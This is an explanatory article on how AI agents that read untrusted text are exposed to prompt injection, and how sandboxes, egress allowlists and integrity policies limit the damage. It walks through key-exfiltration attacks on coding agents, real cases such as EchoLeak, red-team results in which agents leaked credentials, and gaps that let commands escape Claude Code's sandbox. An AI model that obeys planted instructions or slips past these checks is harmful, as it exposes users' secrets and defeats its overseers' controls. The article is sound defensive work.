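# Sandboxes and ingress control for AI agents that read untrusted content

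## Why is it dangerous for an agent to read text from strangers?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools that let it do things like run commands, fetch web pages or send emails, and reading the results. Much of what an agent reads comes from people its user has never met, and some of them plant instructions in the text, hoping the agent will follow them. A sandbox can limit the harm by restricting what the agent can access, and ingress control can limit it by restricting what reaches the agent and what the agent may do after reading it.

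### The agent loop

At each step the model receives a context, which is all the text it has to work from: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call. An ordinary program around the model, usually called the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again, and the loop continues until the task is done. Both the results and the actions pass largely through third-party services, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body.

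The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. Markers show where the user's request ends and a tool result begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learned how much weight to give them only through training. No mechanism inside the model prevents it from treating a sentence in a tool result as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes the user's words and everyone else's as "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

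Willison, a programmer, had earlier coined the name "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this mixing, after SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's input as part of a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to produce text its developer forbids. The kind that matters most for agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer or account. The instructions can be in a web page that a search will find, an email, or a comment in code that a programmer imports, and they can be invisible to a human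 reader.

Untrusted input is any text or file that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered, so it includes a great deal of ordinary material. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat model that classifies the developer's instructions as trusted and the user's own words as trusted with some reservations. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's own stored memory.

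### A bug report that contains an instruction

Suppose the maintainer of a software library keeps its code in a public repository, where anyone with an account can report a bug. A stranger files a report that mostly describes a plausible crash, but further down it contains an instruction to read a file of secret keys on the maintainer's machine and post the contents to an outside address. The maintainer glances at the title and asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

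The agent's first tool call fetches the report, which puts the stranger's text in the context. If the model treats the planted instruction as part of the job, its second call opens the key file, which adds the keys to the context, and a third call posts them. The agent may then fix the crash, so the maintainer sees finished work and no sign of trouble. The agent had permission to make every one of those calls, so no one had to break into anything. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own agent security, notes that after such a theft the logs show only a successful, authorised call.

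Similar cases have occurred. In 2025 researchers found an exploit in GitHub's official MCP server, a program that gives agents access to GitHub through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to Willison, the server could read public bug reports that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that leaked the private data. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft Copilot, where an email with planted instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

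### What the theft needs

Willison's "lethal trifecta" names the conditions that together make this kind of theft possible:

- The agent has access to private data. In the example, it can open the key file.
- The agent takes in untrusted content, here the stranger's bug report.
- The agent has some way to send data out, here a request to an outside address.

A stranger's text can make an agent leak keys only if the agent reads that text, can open the key file, and can send data out. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a rule against combining all three as one possible safeguard for riskier uses, but warns that it makes agents less useful. That loss is considerable, because people mostly want agents that can read their files and deal with the outside world.

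The way out for stolen data is the hardest of the three to recognise. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image from an address that contains the stolen text, or by showing the user a link to click. In the bug-report example, a public reply to the report would leak the data just as effectively as a connection to an unfamiliar server.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads the stranger's report and can change the code could also delete files or add a security hole, even without access to private data or an outgoing connection. A later design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, also covers such actions.

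### How often injections succeed

Developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, and the models have become much better at it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported success rates on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark of about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure and changes the attack.

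Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the report of test results released with the model, uses a newer benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection. Its 28 scenarios include coding and operating a computer through its screen. Participants in a red-teaming competition looked for attacks that would make a model leak private data, destroy files or move money, and the testers kept 1,130 that worked well across models. Because these attacks are fixed, the scores don't measure how well a model resists an attacker who rewrites the attack after every failure.

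| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | not given | 43.9% |

Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own models and its rivals'. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

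Gray Swan later published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, they succeeded 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The attacks may differ from those in Anthropic's test, so the two sets of figures can't be used to rank Gemini against Opus 5, but they do show that only some models have low rates. Someone who runs an agent on Nemotron can expect a planted instruction to work eventually.

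Even for one model, the attack success rate depends on the setting. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in Anthropic's coding test, compared with 29.7% in its browser test. The two tests differed in their attacks and number of tries, but the gap is wide enough that a good coding score is weak evidence of how the same model will behave on the open web.

### What a small failure rate means

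The coding test most closely matches the bug-report example. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

If every attempt had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰, or about 67%, and the attacker would be expected to break about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke only 13, so the successes were concentrated in scenarios with a weakness that could be exploited repeatedly, while most scenarios resisted all 200 attempts. Across the 13 broken scenarios, the average success rate was about 1.7% per attempt, three times the overall rate. The maintainer in the example can't know in advance which kind of scenario the repository resembles.

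Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are attacking, and each failed try raises the risk that someone notices. These obstacles are weaker with a public repository, because the stranger can set up a similar agent at home and rehearse there before filing anything. The same report may also reach many other people's agents that read the repository. If 10,000 agent runs read a single report that works 0.2% of the time, the attack will succeed in about 20 of them.

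### Why better training is not enough

Databases can reliably prevent SQL injection because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets a parser separate code from data. A database can fix the structure of a command before it inserts the visitor's input, so nothing in the input can act as a command. Narisetty and colleagues argue that natural language has no such grammar, and that models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions in a bug report, but it can't guarantee that the model will resist wording nobody has tried yet.

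*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) interprets the Opus 5 results the same way. Schneier, a security technologist, thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). Filters that screen text before the model sees it are limited too, because attackers who adapt to them usually get through.

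The results of training also depend on the attacks used. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models so that it could find and fix their weaknesses before wider release. But more attacks do not always produce a stronger defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on the output of two automated attack tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks succeeded against the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the larger collection mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team had chosen them as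 known weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of the study's four setups.

The team's own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks almost never worked, but attackers who kept rewriting their attacks for about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the weak spots.

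Checks outside the model can lower the rate of successful attacks further. In Anthropic's browser test, with 129 environments and 10 attempts at each, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards. None succeeded after Anthropic added checks on incoming tool results and outgoing actions. This is a strong result, but even if all 1,290 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be about 0.2%. In its account of containment, Anthropic concludes that model-level protection will never be complete and "can't stand alone".

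### Where the controls sit

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that should be trusted to different degrees. The bug-report example has three. The report crosses the first when it enters the agent's context, the agent's commands cross the second when they access files on the maintainer's machine, and the keys cross the third when they are sent to the outside address.

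Ingress control is the set of rules on what may enter a system, in what form, after which checks and with what authority. The maintainer could let the agent see only reports from known contributors, or give it a short structured summary instead of the stranger's own words. Another rule could let the agent read the full report but then remove its permission to open private files. Even a trusted tool can return untrustworthy results. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and still loads a poisoned file into the model's context.

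The sandbox is at the second crossing. It is an execution environment that limits the files, processes, network addresses and credentials a program can reach. The machine and software outside it are the host, and the folder the agent may change is the workspace. If the key file stays on the host, the agent cannot open it, even if the model tries to follow the planted instruction.

Egress control governs the last crossing by restricting where data may be sent and by which route. It usually relies on an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. The stranger's address would not be on the list, so the request would fail. Many sandboxes include egress control as their network rule.

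An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why it matters to limit an agent's access to secrets and its outgoing requests, even when no stranger's text is involved. A researcher on the company's internal attack team emailed an employee a ready-made prompt to run. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the text arrived through the user, which made this a direct injection, a rule against trusting strangers' content would not have stopped it. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

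Restricting an agent's access can also keep it from doing its job. An agent that fixes bugs has to download packages, run tests and hand back its changes, so its sandbox needs openings to the network and to the maintainer's files. An attacker can try to use the same openings by planting instructions in text the agent reads.

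## How did older security practice control what comes in?

In the 1970s, the US Air Force was developing a computer that many users could share, including for classified work, and most of the research concerned keeping secrets from getting out. Kenneth Biba instead studied how bad data could get in and corrupt something people rely on. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) sets out several possible policies he considered, and "the Biba model" now usually refers to the strictest of them.

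### Biba's rules

Biba divides a system into subjects (running programs) and objects (the files and other stores they use). Each has an integrity level, written i(s) for a subject and i(o) for an object. An object's level depends on how much harm someone could do by sabotaging it, and a subject's level depends mainly on how far the authorities trust its user. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. A secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba gives integrity its own scale.

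The strict integrity policy has three rules:

- A subject may read an object only if i(s) ≤ i(o), so it never takes in anything less trustworthy than itself.
- A subject may modify an object only if i(o) ≤ i(s), so it never changes anything more trustworthy than itself.
- A subject s₁ may call another subject s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁), so it can't get a more trusted program to act for it.

The rules on reading and modifying stop bad data from spreading upward. Suppose a program s₁ reads a file o₁ and then writes to a file o₂. The read requires i(s₁) ≤ i(o₁) and the write requires i(o₂) ≤ i(s₁), so i(o₂) ≤ i(o₁). The same is true of each further step, so no chain of programs can carry data to a higher level than it came from.

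This protection is expensive, because a trusted program can't open an untrusted file at all. Biba's low-water-mark policy allows the read but lowers the reader's level afterwards:

i(s) := min(i(s), i(o))

The rules on modifying and calling stay the same. Untrusted data still can't move to a higher level, because a program drops to the level of the least trusted data it has read before it can write anything.

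A level combines a grade, for which Biba borrows the military's names, with a set of subject areas such as logistics or simulation. Two levels can therefore differ without either being higher, so "min" means the highest level that is no higher than either. If a Secret program with access to logistics and simulation reads a Top Secret file on logistics alone, the program stays Secret but loses simulation from its subject areas.

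Biba himself thought the low-water-mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program's level can only fall, so after reading one poor file it may lose the right to modify the files it needs for its work until it is restarted. He also considered lowering the level of each file that a program modifies. This would make the damage visible but not prevent it, and careless programs would lower everything to the lowest level.

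His more relaxed ring policy keeps every integrity level fixed and lets a program read anything, but forbids it to modify anything above its own level. Windows Vista did something similar by running Internet Explorer at a low integrity level, so that an attacker who took over the browser shouldn't be able to change system files. The weakness of the ring policy is that each program has to check for itself whether what it reads is safe to use.

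### Certified ways in

Under the strict and low-water-mark policies, data from outside can never become trusted. A bank couldn't operate that way, because every deposit begins as something a customer wrote or typed. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney addressed this problem in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security policy. Computing societies and US government bodies held a workshop in response to the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

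Clark and Wilson call the data that must stay correct, such as a bank's ledger, constrained data. Everything else, including whatever customers type, is unconstrained. Users can change constrained data only by running procedures that someone has examined and certified to take the data from one valid state to another.

Unconstrained data can enter the trusted set through such a procedure, but the procedure must be certified to either make a valid change or reject the input and change nothing, for every possible input. A deposit procedure might check that the account exists and that the amount is a positive number below some limit. It would write the ledger entry if both checks pass and reject the input otherwise.

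Testing the procedure on a thousand typical deposits wouldn't meet the standard of "every possible input", because an attacker will look for one that nobody tested. Meeting it requires an exact definition of a valid input. *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, guidance by Bratus from the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends writing a formal model of the data format and generating the checking code from it automatically. The code should then provably carry out every check, including checks on how values relate to one another. For instance, a file might state the wrong length for one of its fields, which can corrupt the program that reads the file.

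### How an import gateway works

Governments face the same problem when they bring files into protected networks. They use gateways called cross domain solutions, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) describes as a way to securely connect networks with different security policies and levels of trust.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a design for such gateways called "Pattern: Safely Importing Data". It has three main parts:

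1. The gateway transforms a complex file, such as a Word document, into a simple format.
2. A one-way link carries the result towards the protected network. This is often a data diode, a device whose hardware can't send anything back.
3. A separate component verifies the simple file before releasing it.

*Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, which sells file-cleaning software, says the verification component checks that the file follows the rules of its format and that its values make sense.

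The transformation comes first because complex formats are hard to check. A program that can read every feature of a Word document is large and probably has bugs, and an attacker may be able to build a document that takes control of it. The verifier only has to read the simple format, so it can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Even if attackers take over the transforming program, they can only send on simple files that pass the verifier's checks, and the one-way link prevents them from receiving any reply. *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* (Tutin, 2023) describes a Glasswall design that transforms files in software and verifies them in programmable hardware. Hardware can protect a boundary robustly but handles complex data poorly, so the design leaves the complex files to software.

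In New Zealand's security manual, *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter by the signals intelligence agency GCSB, says that converting a file to another format separates the data from the format that presents it. This often removes an exploit or disrupts it enough to make it fail. Examples include converting a PowerPoint presentation into a series of images, a spreadsheet into comma-separated values and a PDF into plain text. The agency considers conversion safer than sanitisation, which removes the active parts of a file and keeps the rest. GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) claims only that conversion can destroy "most malicious active content". For classified systems, it requires a dedicated filtering product but only recommends conversion.

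A gateway needs a rule for files that fail its checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Data transfers* (2026) covers files that people bring in by hand, for example on a USB stick. Staff must scan them for malicious and active content and quarantine any that fail until someone reviews them and decides whether to release them. GCSB adds that the reviewer must be a trusted person other than the sender. The Australian rules also require a log of every transfer, ideally showing who authorised each one and why. Organisations must check part of the log every month, and all of it for Secret and Top Secret systems.

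Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the UK's NCSC will gradually replace its import and export patterns with new ones. The new guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), says that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate the risk. It asks organisations to work out which data needs to move and what threatens it, then to build a sequence of controls that adds confidence at each stage. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the guidance has six new design principles, with template patterns to follow.

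### A CV passes through the gateway

In December 2025, the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The post gives the example of a CV containing hidden instructions for a recruiter's language model to approve the candidate.

Suppose a candidate for a government job uploads such a CV as a Word document inside a zip archive. The document contains the hidden sentence in white letters on a white page. It also contains a macro (a small program that runs inside Word) that would download malware, and an image that exploits an undiscovered bug in the software that displays it. The gateway combines the British pattern with checks from the New Zealand manual.

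| Step | What it removes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Check the file type by its contents and compare it with an allowlist | Programs disguised as documents | The archive and the CV, which are both permitted types |
| Unpack the archive within fixed limits and check each file inside | Archives built to exhaust memory, and files the gateway can't inspect | The CV with all its contents |
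| Scan with several antivirus engines | Malware the engines recognise | A newly written macro, the unknown image exploit and the hidden sentence |
| Convert the document to plain text | The macro, the image, the author's metadata and the text colour | The sentence, now in ordinary text |
| Send the text over a one-way link | Any reply to the attacker through the gateway | The sentence |
| Verify characters, lengths and layout | Malformed output, including output from a hijacked converter | The sentence, which consists of ordinary words |

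A virus scanner alone would leave the department exposed to the macro, the image and the sentence. Scanners look for known malware or signs that resemble it, and a careful attacker can test a new macro against the common products before sending it. Conversion copies only the text into the new file, so it removes the macro and the image without having to identify either as dangerous.

The hidden sentence survives conversion because it is text, but it becomes visible, so a human recruiter who reads the converted CV would probably notice it. Converting the page to an image instead would remove any words in exactly the background colour, but the candidate could use pale grey or put the instruction in the middle of a long personal statement.

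A commercial service works similarly. Deep Secure's *Government Safely Uploading Data* (2020) describes a government portal where citizens submit documents and images. The service extracts the valid business information from each upload, builds a new file in the original format, verifies it and discards the original. The company calls the new file "risk-free". That may be nearly true for software that only displays the file, but it isn't true for a language model that reads the text, because the service preserves what the citizen wrote, including any instructions aimed at the model.

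Not every organisation needs all these steps. Everfox, another security company, describes increasingly strong and complex defences for a business whose customers upload PDFs. The right choice depends on the threat and on how much damage an attack could do.

### Limits on who may send data

A research data safe haven controls who can send files, unlike a gateway, which inspects files from anyone. It is a closed computing environment where researchers work with sensitive data from suppliers who have agreed to contracts and procedures. In one such system, documented in Data Safe Haven's *Data ingress process*, the parties first classify the data by sensitivity. The system manager then sends the supplier a short-lived upload token, preferably over a separate secure channel such as encrypted email. The supplier should also provide the fixed IP address it will upload from. An attacker who stole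 the token would have little time to use it and would have to connect from that address.

Inside the environment, the data sits on a read-only filesystem, so researchers can't alter the originals. They can also detect changes by comparing checksums, short strings computed from each file that change if even one bit of the file changes. The documentation suggests uploading the list of checksums with the data. This reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace the data during the upload can also replace the list. The New Zealand manual mentions checking a file against a hash that the sender supplies separately, which avoids this weakness.

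None of these measures checks the dataset's content. They work because the researchers have reason to trust the supplier and need to confirm only that the data came from it and arrived unchanged. An agent that searches the web or reads public bug reports has no such reason to trust the people who wrote the text.

### Why the repair for SQL injection does not work here

The standard fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The website first sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the student whose name is ___". It supplies the name a visitor typed only after the database has worked out the command's structure. This works for every possible name, so it meets Clark and Wilson's standard.

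David C argues that language models can't have an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. A prompt can mark which parts are data, but the underlying technology doesn't enforce that distinction. He concludes there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

Biba's report treats running a file as a form of reading it, because a program gets its instructions by reading them. An ordinary operating system can still let a program read a file without running it, but a language model has no equivalent setting, so any text it reads could act as an instruction. Under the strict integrity policy, a trusted agent couldn't read a stranger's bug report.

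This is also why conversion fails. It protects ordinary software by removing dangerous parts of a file, such as macros, that the reader usually doesn't need. But the dangerous part of the CV is a sentence, and the recruiter needs the CV's sentences. To remove only the hidden one, a converter would have to interpret it and determine whether it belongs there. A second language model could try, but nobody could certify that it would work correctly on every possible CV, and the hidden sentence might steer that model too.

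David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with special privileges uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He says developers should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and limit the damage with controls that don't depend on a model. If the remaining risk is still too great, he suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

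He also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may expose an attacker who is still refining an attack, though not one who has rehearsed it elsewhere.

David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many website owners had adopted SQL and done little to protect their sites. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. Prompt injection may turn out worse, because SQL injection had a complete fix that website owners could choose to use.

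### What still works for agents

Some older controls don't depend on separating instructions from data, and these are still useful. One is to accept typed fields instead of free text. The New Zealand manual recommends checking that numeric fields contain only numbers, that other fields use a defined set of characters, and that everything has an acceptable length. How much this protects an agent depends on the kind of field. Suppose the recruitment system reduces each CV to years of experience from 0 to 50, one of five levels of education, and a yes or no for a driving licence. There are 51 × 5 × 2 = 510 possible results, and the developers could check how the system handles each one. But a field of 200 letters and spaces has about 10²⁸⁶ possible values, and it could hold an instruction that passes the checks on characters and length.

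Typed fields can still contain false information. A candidate with two years of experience can claim ten, or a planted instruction can make a model fill in the wrong number. The fields also leave out whatever doesn't fit them, which for a CV may be most of what a recruiter wants to know. If the original is free text, something has to read it to fill in the fields. One option is a quarantined reader, a model that has no tools and can return only restricted output.

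Limits on the source can also apply to agents. A maintainer can let an agent read bug reports only from known contributors, much as a safe haven accepts data only from known suppliers. The weakness is that trusted people pass on text from strangers. A contributor may paste a customer's email into a report, and a digital signature on that report would prove who sent it but not who wrote each sentence.

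The remaining control is to lower an agent's authority when it reads something untrusted. David C takes up a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule closely resembles Biba's low-water mark, and later agent designs implement it with integrity labels. Most agents without such a rule resemble programs under Biba's ring policy, because they can read anything without losing privileges and must judge for themselves what is safe.

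Under Biba's rules, reading the stranger's report would lower the integrity level of the maintainer's coding agent, so it could no longer add a security hole to the library's trusted code. It could still read the key file, because a low-integrity program may read more trustworthy data, and send the keys to an outside address, because that address has low integrity too. Biba's rules protect trusted things from corruption, and stopping theft takes a matching set of rules for secrecy. Those rules let a program read only data at or below its own secrecy level and write only to places at or above it, so an agent cleared to read the keys couldn't post them in public.

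The rule David C recommends covers more, since a stranger has no right to open the key file or change the code. But if the agent opens the key file before reading the bug report, the keys are already in its context. It could then publish them in a comment on the report, because any stranger is allowed to comment.

Lowering an agent's authority also has the drawback Biba found in 1977. The maintainer asked the agent to fix a bug, but after reading the report, the agent can no longer change the code. Restarting the agent would restore its authority but erase everything it had learned from the report, unless some of that information could be carried over in a safe form, such as the number of a failing test.

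Whatever rule the maintainer chooses, ordinary software outside the model has to enforce it. The MITRE report assigns enforcement to a reference monitor, a component that checks every access, that nobody can alter without authority, and that provably follows the policy. A language model told to police itself would not meet these requirements, because the text it reads can change its behaviour and nobody can prove how it will respond to every input.

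## What does a sandbox stop an agent from touching?

Web browsers of the 1990s passed many downloaded files to separate helper programs. A PostScript document, a common format for printed pages, might open in a viewer called Ghostview. PostScript is also a programming language, so displaying a document meant running its author's code. Ghostscript, the interpreter that ran it, had more than 60,000 lines of code, and older versions let a malicious document start other programs and read or change the user's files.

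Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, described Janus, a program that confined helper applications. They assumed that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is restricted, and they called this confinement "sandboxing", a word others had already used in a slightly different setting. They expected large programs to keep having bugs and thought it hopeless to rewrite or patch each one. They also ruled out a network filter, because it would have to understand every file format.

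### How Janus confined a document viewer

A program can calculate freely in its own memory, but it must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Janus ran as a separate process and used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system to intercept the helper's dangerous calls before the system carried them out.

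A configuration file listed the policy modules that Janus used to check each call. A module could allow the call, deny it or return no decision, and Janus followed the last decision returned. If no module explicitly allowed a call, Janus blocked it. A forgotten rule therefore left the helper with too little access rather than too much, and someone would notice the missing access.

Under the sample policy, the helper had full access to one directory and everything below it. Janus refused any path containing "..", which leads to the directory above. The helper could also read shared libraries and a few configuration files. It could start child processes under the same rules, and it could send signals only to itself and its children. Its only network connection went to the display through a filter, because any program with direct access to the display could interfere with every other program's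 windows.

Janus checked each attempt to open a file but let all reads and writes through, because a program can write only to a file it has already opened. Checks like this had a negligible effect on speed.

Janus worked without needing to detect anything wrong with the document. A sandbox for an agent likewise works whether or not the model follows malicious instructions. The hard part is deciding what to allow. A document viewer needs a window and some temporary files, while a coding agent needs a command line, the project's files and often the internet.

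### Why permission prompts were not enough

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own machine. When it launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reasoned that developers could judge these requests because they understand shell commands and already install software from strangers several times a week.

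Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts, and they approved about 93% of them. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, and a careful user would approve it too, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be a better measure. But someone who has approved almost every request all morning is less likely to notice the one that reads a key file.

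Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can run commands without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure measures convenience more than security, since it doesn't count prevented attacks. But users now see about 16 prompts for every 100 they saw before, and these include the requests that deserve the most attention, which are those to contact a new address or run something outside the sandbox.

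A sandbox can also block harmful actions that even a perfectly attentive user might miss, because a permission check happens before a command runs and depends on the command's text. "Run the tests" looks harmless, but the tests are programs, and a planted instruction may already have led the agent to change them. As Anthropic points out, the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, so the limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

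Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This supervision depends on the user noticing that the agent has gone off track, which becomes harder as commands get longer and when several agents work at once.

Another option is to let a model review the requests. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this with a classifier, which blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic treats the classifier as an additional layer, not a substitute for a sandbox. OpenAI gives a similar reason for sandboxing its coding agent, Codex, in *Sandbox*, which says the user no longer has to trust only the agent's intentions.

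### One command in Claude Code's sandbox

Suppose the maintainer from the earlier example uses Claude Code, and the stranger's bug report has fooled the model. The agent runs a shell command that would read the file of secret keys and post the contents to an outside address.

Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default, so the command runs in one only if the maintainer has turned it on. If the maintainer has also chosen the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, the command starts in the sandbox without a prompt. On a Mac, the built-in Seatbelt framework enforces the limits. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap gives the command a restricted view of the machine.

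**Reading files.** The command first opens the key file, which the sandbox allows by default. A sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, this includes the folders where developers usually keep their SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so the maintainer must name them or turn on a setting that blocks reads from the home directory and other places that hold user files.

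**Writing files.** The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the maintainer has added. Some files inside these folders stay protected, including Claude Code's settings, the shell's startup files and Git hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically. A command that could edit the settings could give itself more permissions, or add a program that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. To remove the protection from any one of these files, the maintainer has to turn off file isolation altogether.

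**Processes and system calls.** Any program that a command starts inherits the command's limits, as in Janus. But a command can try to get a program outside the sandbox to act for it. On a Mac, the sandbox therefore blocks Apple Events, the messages that one application uses to control another. On Linux, programs often communicate through Unix sockets. A command that can reach the socket of Docker, a program for running containers, effectively has access to the whole host. Claude Code can block these sockets with seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls, but the filter is optional and some users must install it separately.

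**Network.** The command then tries to post the keys. It can connect only to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted connections. The proxy checks the requested hostname against an allowlist that starts empty. It also blocks an allowed hostname that leads only to a local address, such as the one where a cloud machine can fetch information about itself.

The stranger's address isn't on the list of allowed hosts, so in the ordinary interactive mode Claude Code prompts the maintainer to allow or refuse it. The prompt names the unfamiliar host, but the keys are still stolen if the maintainer allows the connection. A stricter setting blocks every unlisted host without prompting. If the maintainer has turned off all permission prompts and the stricter setting isn't on, Claude Code allows the connection and the keys are sent to the stranger.

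The file and network limits also protect each other. Without network limits, an agent that has been taken over could send out any key it can read. It could also get around network limits if file limits didn't stop it from changing a program or startup file that later runs with full network access.

### Ways around the command sandbox

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it again outside. This helps with legitimate programs that don't work in a sandbox, but it also lets a model under a stranger's influence request an exception. In Claude Code's manual mode, the maintainer sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". However, a standing rule that approves a command also approves its retry, so if the maintainer once approved all uses of a common download tool, the agent can use that tool outside the sandbox without a prompt. Another setting disables retries.

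The agent also has tools that run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web follow permission rules instead. If the maintainer blocks the key file in the sandbox's settings, the file-reading tool can still open it, and the sandbox's allowlist doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. A permission rule against reading the key file is safer because Claude Code also applies it to sandboxed commands.

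Local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in its work, do too.

The maintainer can put everything behind one boundary by running Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which uses the same Seatbelt and bubblewrap controls. Anthropic says users should always do this when they turn off permission prompts, because the command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

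A container can be much stricter than the default command sandbox. An example container in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* can reach the network only through a socket to a proxy outside it. Its file system, including the project, is read-only except for temporary folders that are deleted when the container stops. The agent runs without administrator rights and can use at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes, so a runaway program can't exhaust the host's resources.

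### Where the keys should be

A key is safest outside the environment where the agent's commands run. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. Even read-only access to a project can expose secrets, because developers often leave passwords and tokens in configuration files beside the code.

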